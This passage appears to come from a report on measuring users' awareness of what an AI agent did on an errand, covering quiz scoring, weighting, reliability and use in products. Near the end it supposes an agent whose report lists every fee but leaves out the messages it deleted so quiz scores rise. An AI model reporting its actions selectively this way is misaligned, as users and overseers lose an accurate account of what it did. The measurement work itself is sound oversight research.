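The two mistakes she was certain about are the most worrying. Researchers should also do this breakdown separately for the statements she accepted and those she rejected. *I know that I know* reports that people are more confident in correct "yes" answers than in wrong ones, but less confident in correct "no" answers than in wrong ones. High confidence that the agent did not do something may therefore be a poor sign that the user is right.

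So far, every statement has counted equally. Suppose the three true statements she rejected were about the client email, the deleted messages and the bank statement. She knew about the fee because the hotel sent her a receipt. The 12 true statements have a total weight of (3 × 5) + (9 × 1) = 24, and the three she rejected have a weight of 5 + 5 + 1 = 11. Her weighted hit score is therefore 13/24, or 0.54, compared with 0.75 unweighted.

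This score depends on the researchers' judgement about what matters. If they had given the bank statement a weight of 5 as well, she would have scored 13/28, or 0.46. They should set the weights before anyone takes the test and publish the unweighted score too.

### How much one score can show

Luck matters a lot in a test of 20 statements. The 95% confidence interval for the user's score of 75% runs from about 53% to 89%, and the interval for her d-prime runs from about 0.1 to 2.6. She was probably not guessing, because a guesser would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. But the test can't reliably distinguish her from someone who scored 65% or 85%.

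Short tests also have low reliability, so people might rank differently on another set of equally good questions. *Exploring Immersive Multimodal Virtual Reality Training, Affective States, and Ecological Validity* used QASA to test 22 firefighters on a virtual-reality exercise. They judged 68% of statements correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points. The published percentages fit a test of 14 statements. If all 14 were equally hard, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12.5 points among equally knowledgeable people. Luck would then account for about 73% of the variance in the firefighters' scores.

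The true share due to luck may be smaller, since statements that vary in difficulty leave less room for it. But on these figures, a test would need roughly ten times as many statements, or about 140, before 80% of the variation reflected real differences between people. Few people would answer that many questions about a six-minute errand, so a test like this is much better for comparing groups, such as users of two trace designs, than for grading one person.

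Some answers are also easy to infer. Anyone who has seen the request would guess that the agent moved the flight. Balepur and colleagues checked for giveaways by quizzing students who had never seen the code. For the trip, outsiders should take the quiz after seeing only the request. If they average 60%, the user's 75% is only 15 points above what she might have scored without learning anything about the run.

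The researchers also need evidence that the test measures awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* identified 38 tools and found limited evidence of validity and reliability for most of them. A simple check is to have some participants read the whole trace and others read only the agent's short report. If both groups score the same, the test probably doesn't measure what people know about the run.

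Outside a staged study, every run is different, so researchers could fill question templates from each agent's log, as Balepur and colleagues did from each student's code. They might ask every user whether the agent spent money, contacted anyone, deleted anything, opened private files or changed a setting. They should then compare users whose agents did the same kind of thing, for example by reporting what share of the users whose agents made a payment knew about it. If they compared total scores, users with uneventful runs would look well informed just for answering "no" to everything.

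A company might want a pass mark, perhaps before it lets an employee supervise an agent that makes payments. If the mark is 16 out of 20, someone who would get 70% right on a very long test has about a 24% chance of passing, and someone who would get 85% right has about a 17% chance of failing. A user could also score 17 without knowing about the client email, the deleted messages or the fee. The company should require users to know those three facts whatever their total score, and should test them with open questions, because someone who guesses on three true-or-false statements has a one in eight chance of getting them all right.

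### Quizzes in real products

A company that built short quizzes into its agent could study people doing their own errands, with their own money and messages at stake. The main drawback is the time the quizzes would take. At ten seconds each, 20 statements would take more than three minutes, over half as long as the errand. People who already face too many approval prompts would probably also start clicking through the quiz without reading it.

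Asking one question after an occasional run is easier to justify. If 1,000 users each answer one and 75% are right, the 95% confidence interval is about 72% to 78%. This is precise enough to show whether a new report format informs people better, though a single user's answer is almost no evidence of what that user knows. The company should also publish how many people skipped the question, since they may be the least informed.

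Companies could also teach to the test. If the questions are always about fees, a company can have its agent list every fee at the top of the report and leave out the messages it deleted. Scores would rise even if users knew nothing about the deletions. Drawing questions from every consequential action in the log would make this harder, especially if an outside auditor chose them. Teaching to a test that broad could even help users, because the agent would have to report everything it spent, sent, deleted and opened.

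A user who reads a false test statement, such as "The agent told the client you were ill", might later remember it as something that happened. In a study, researchers can correct this after the retest, but a product should show the right answer immediately, with a link to the record. The company could then no longer use that question to measure what she remembers, but a user who wrongly believes she still has a hotel room would find out in time to book another.
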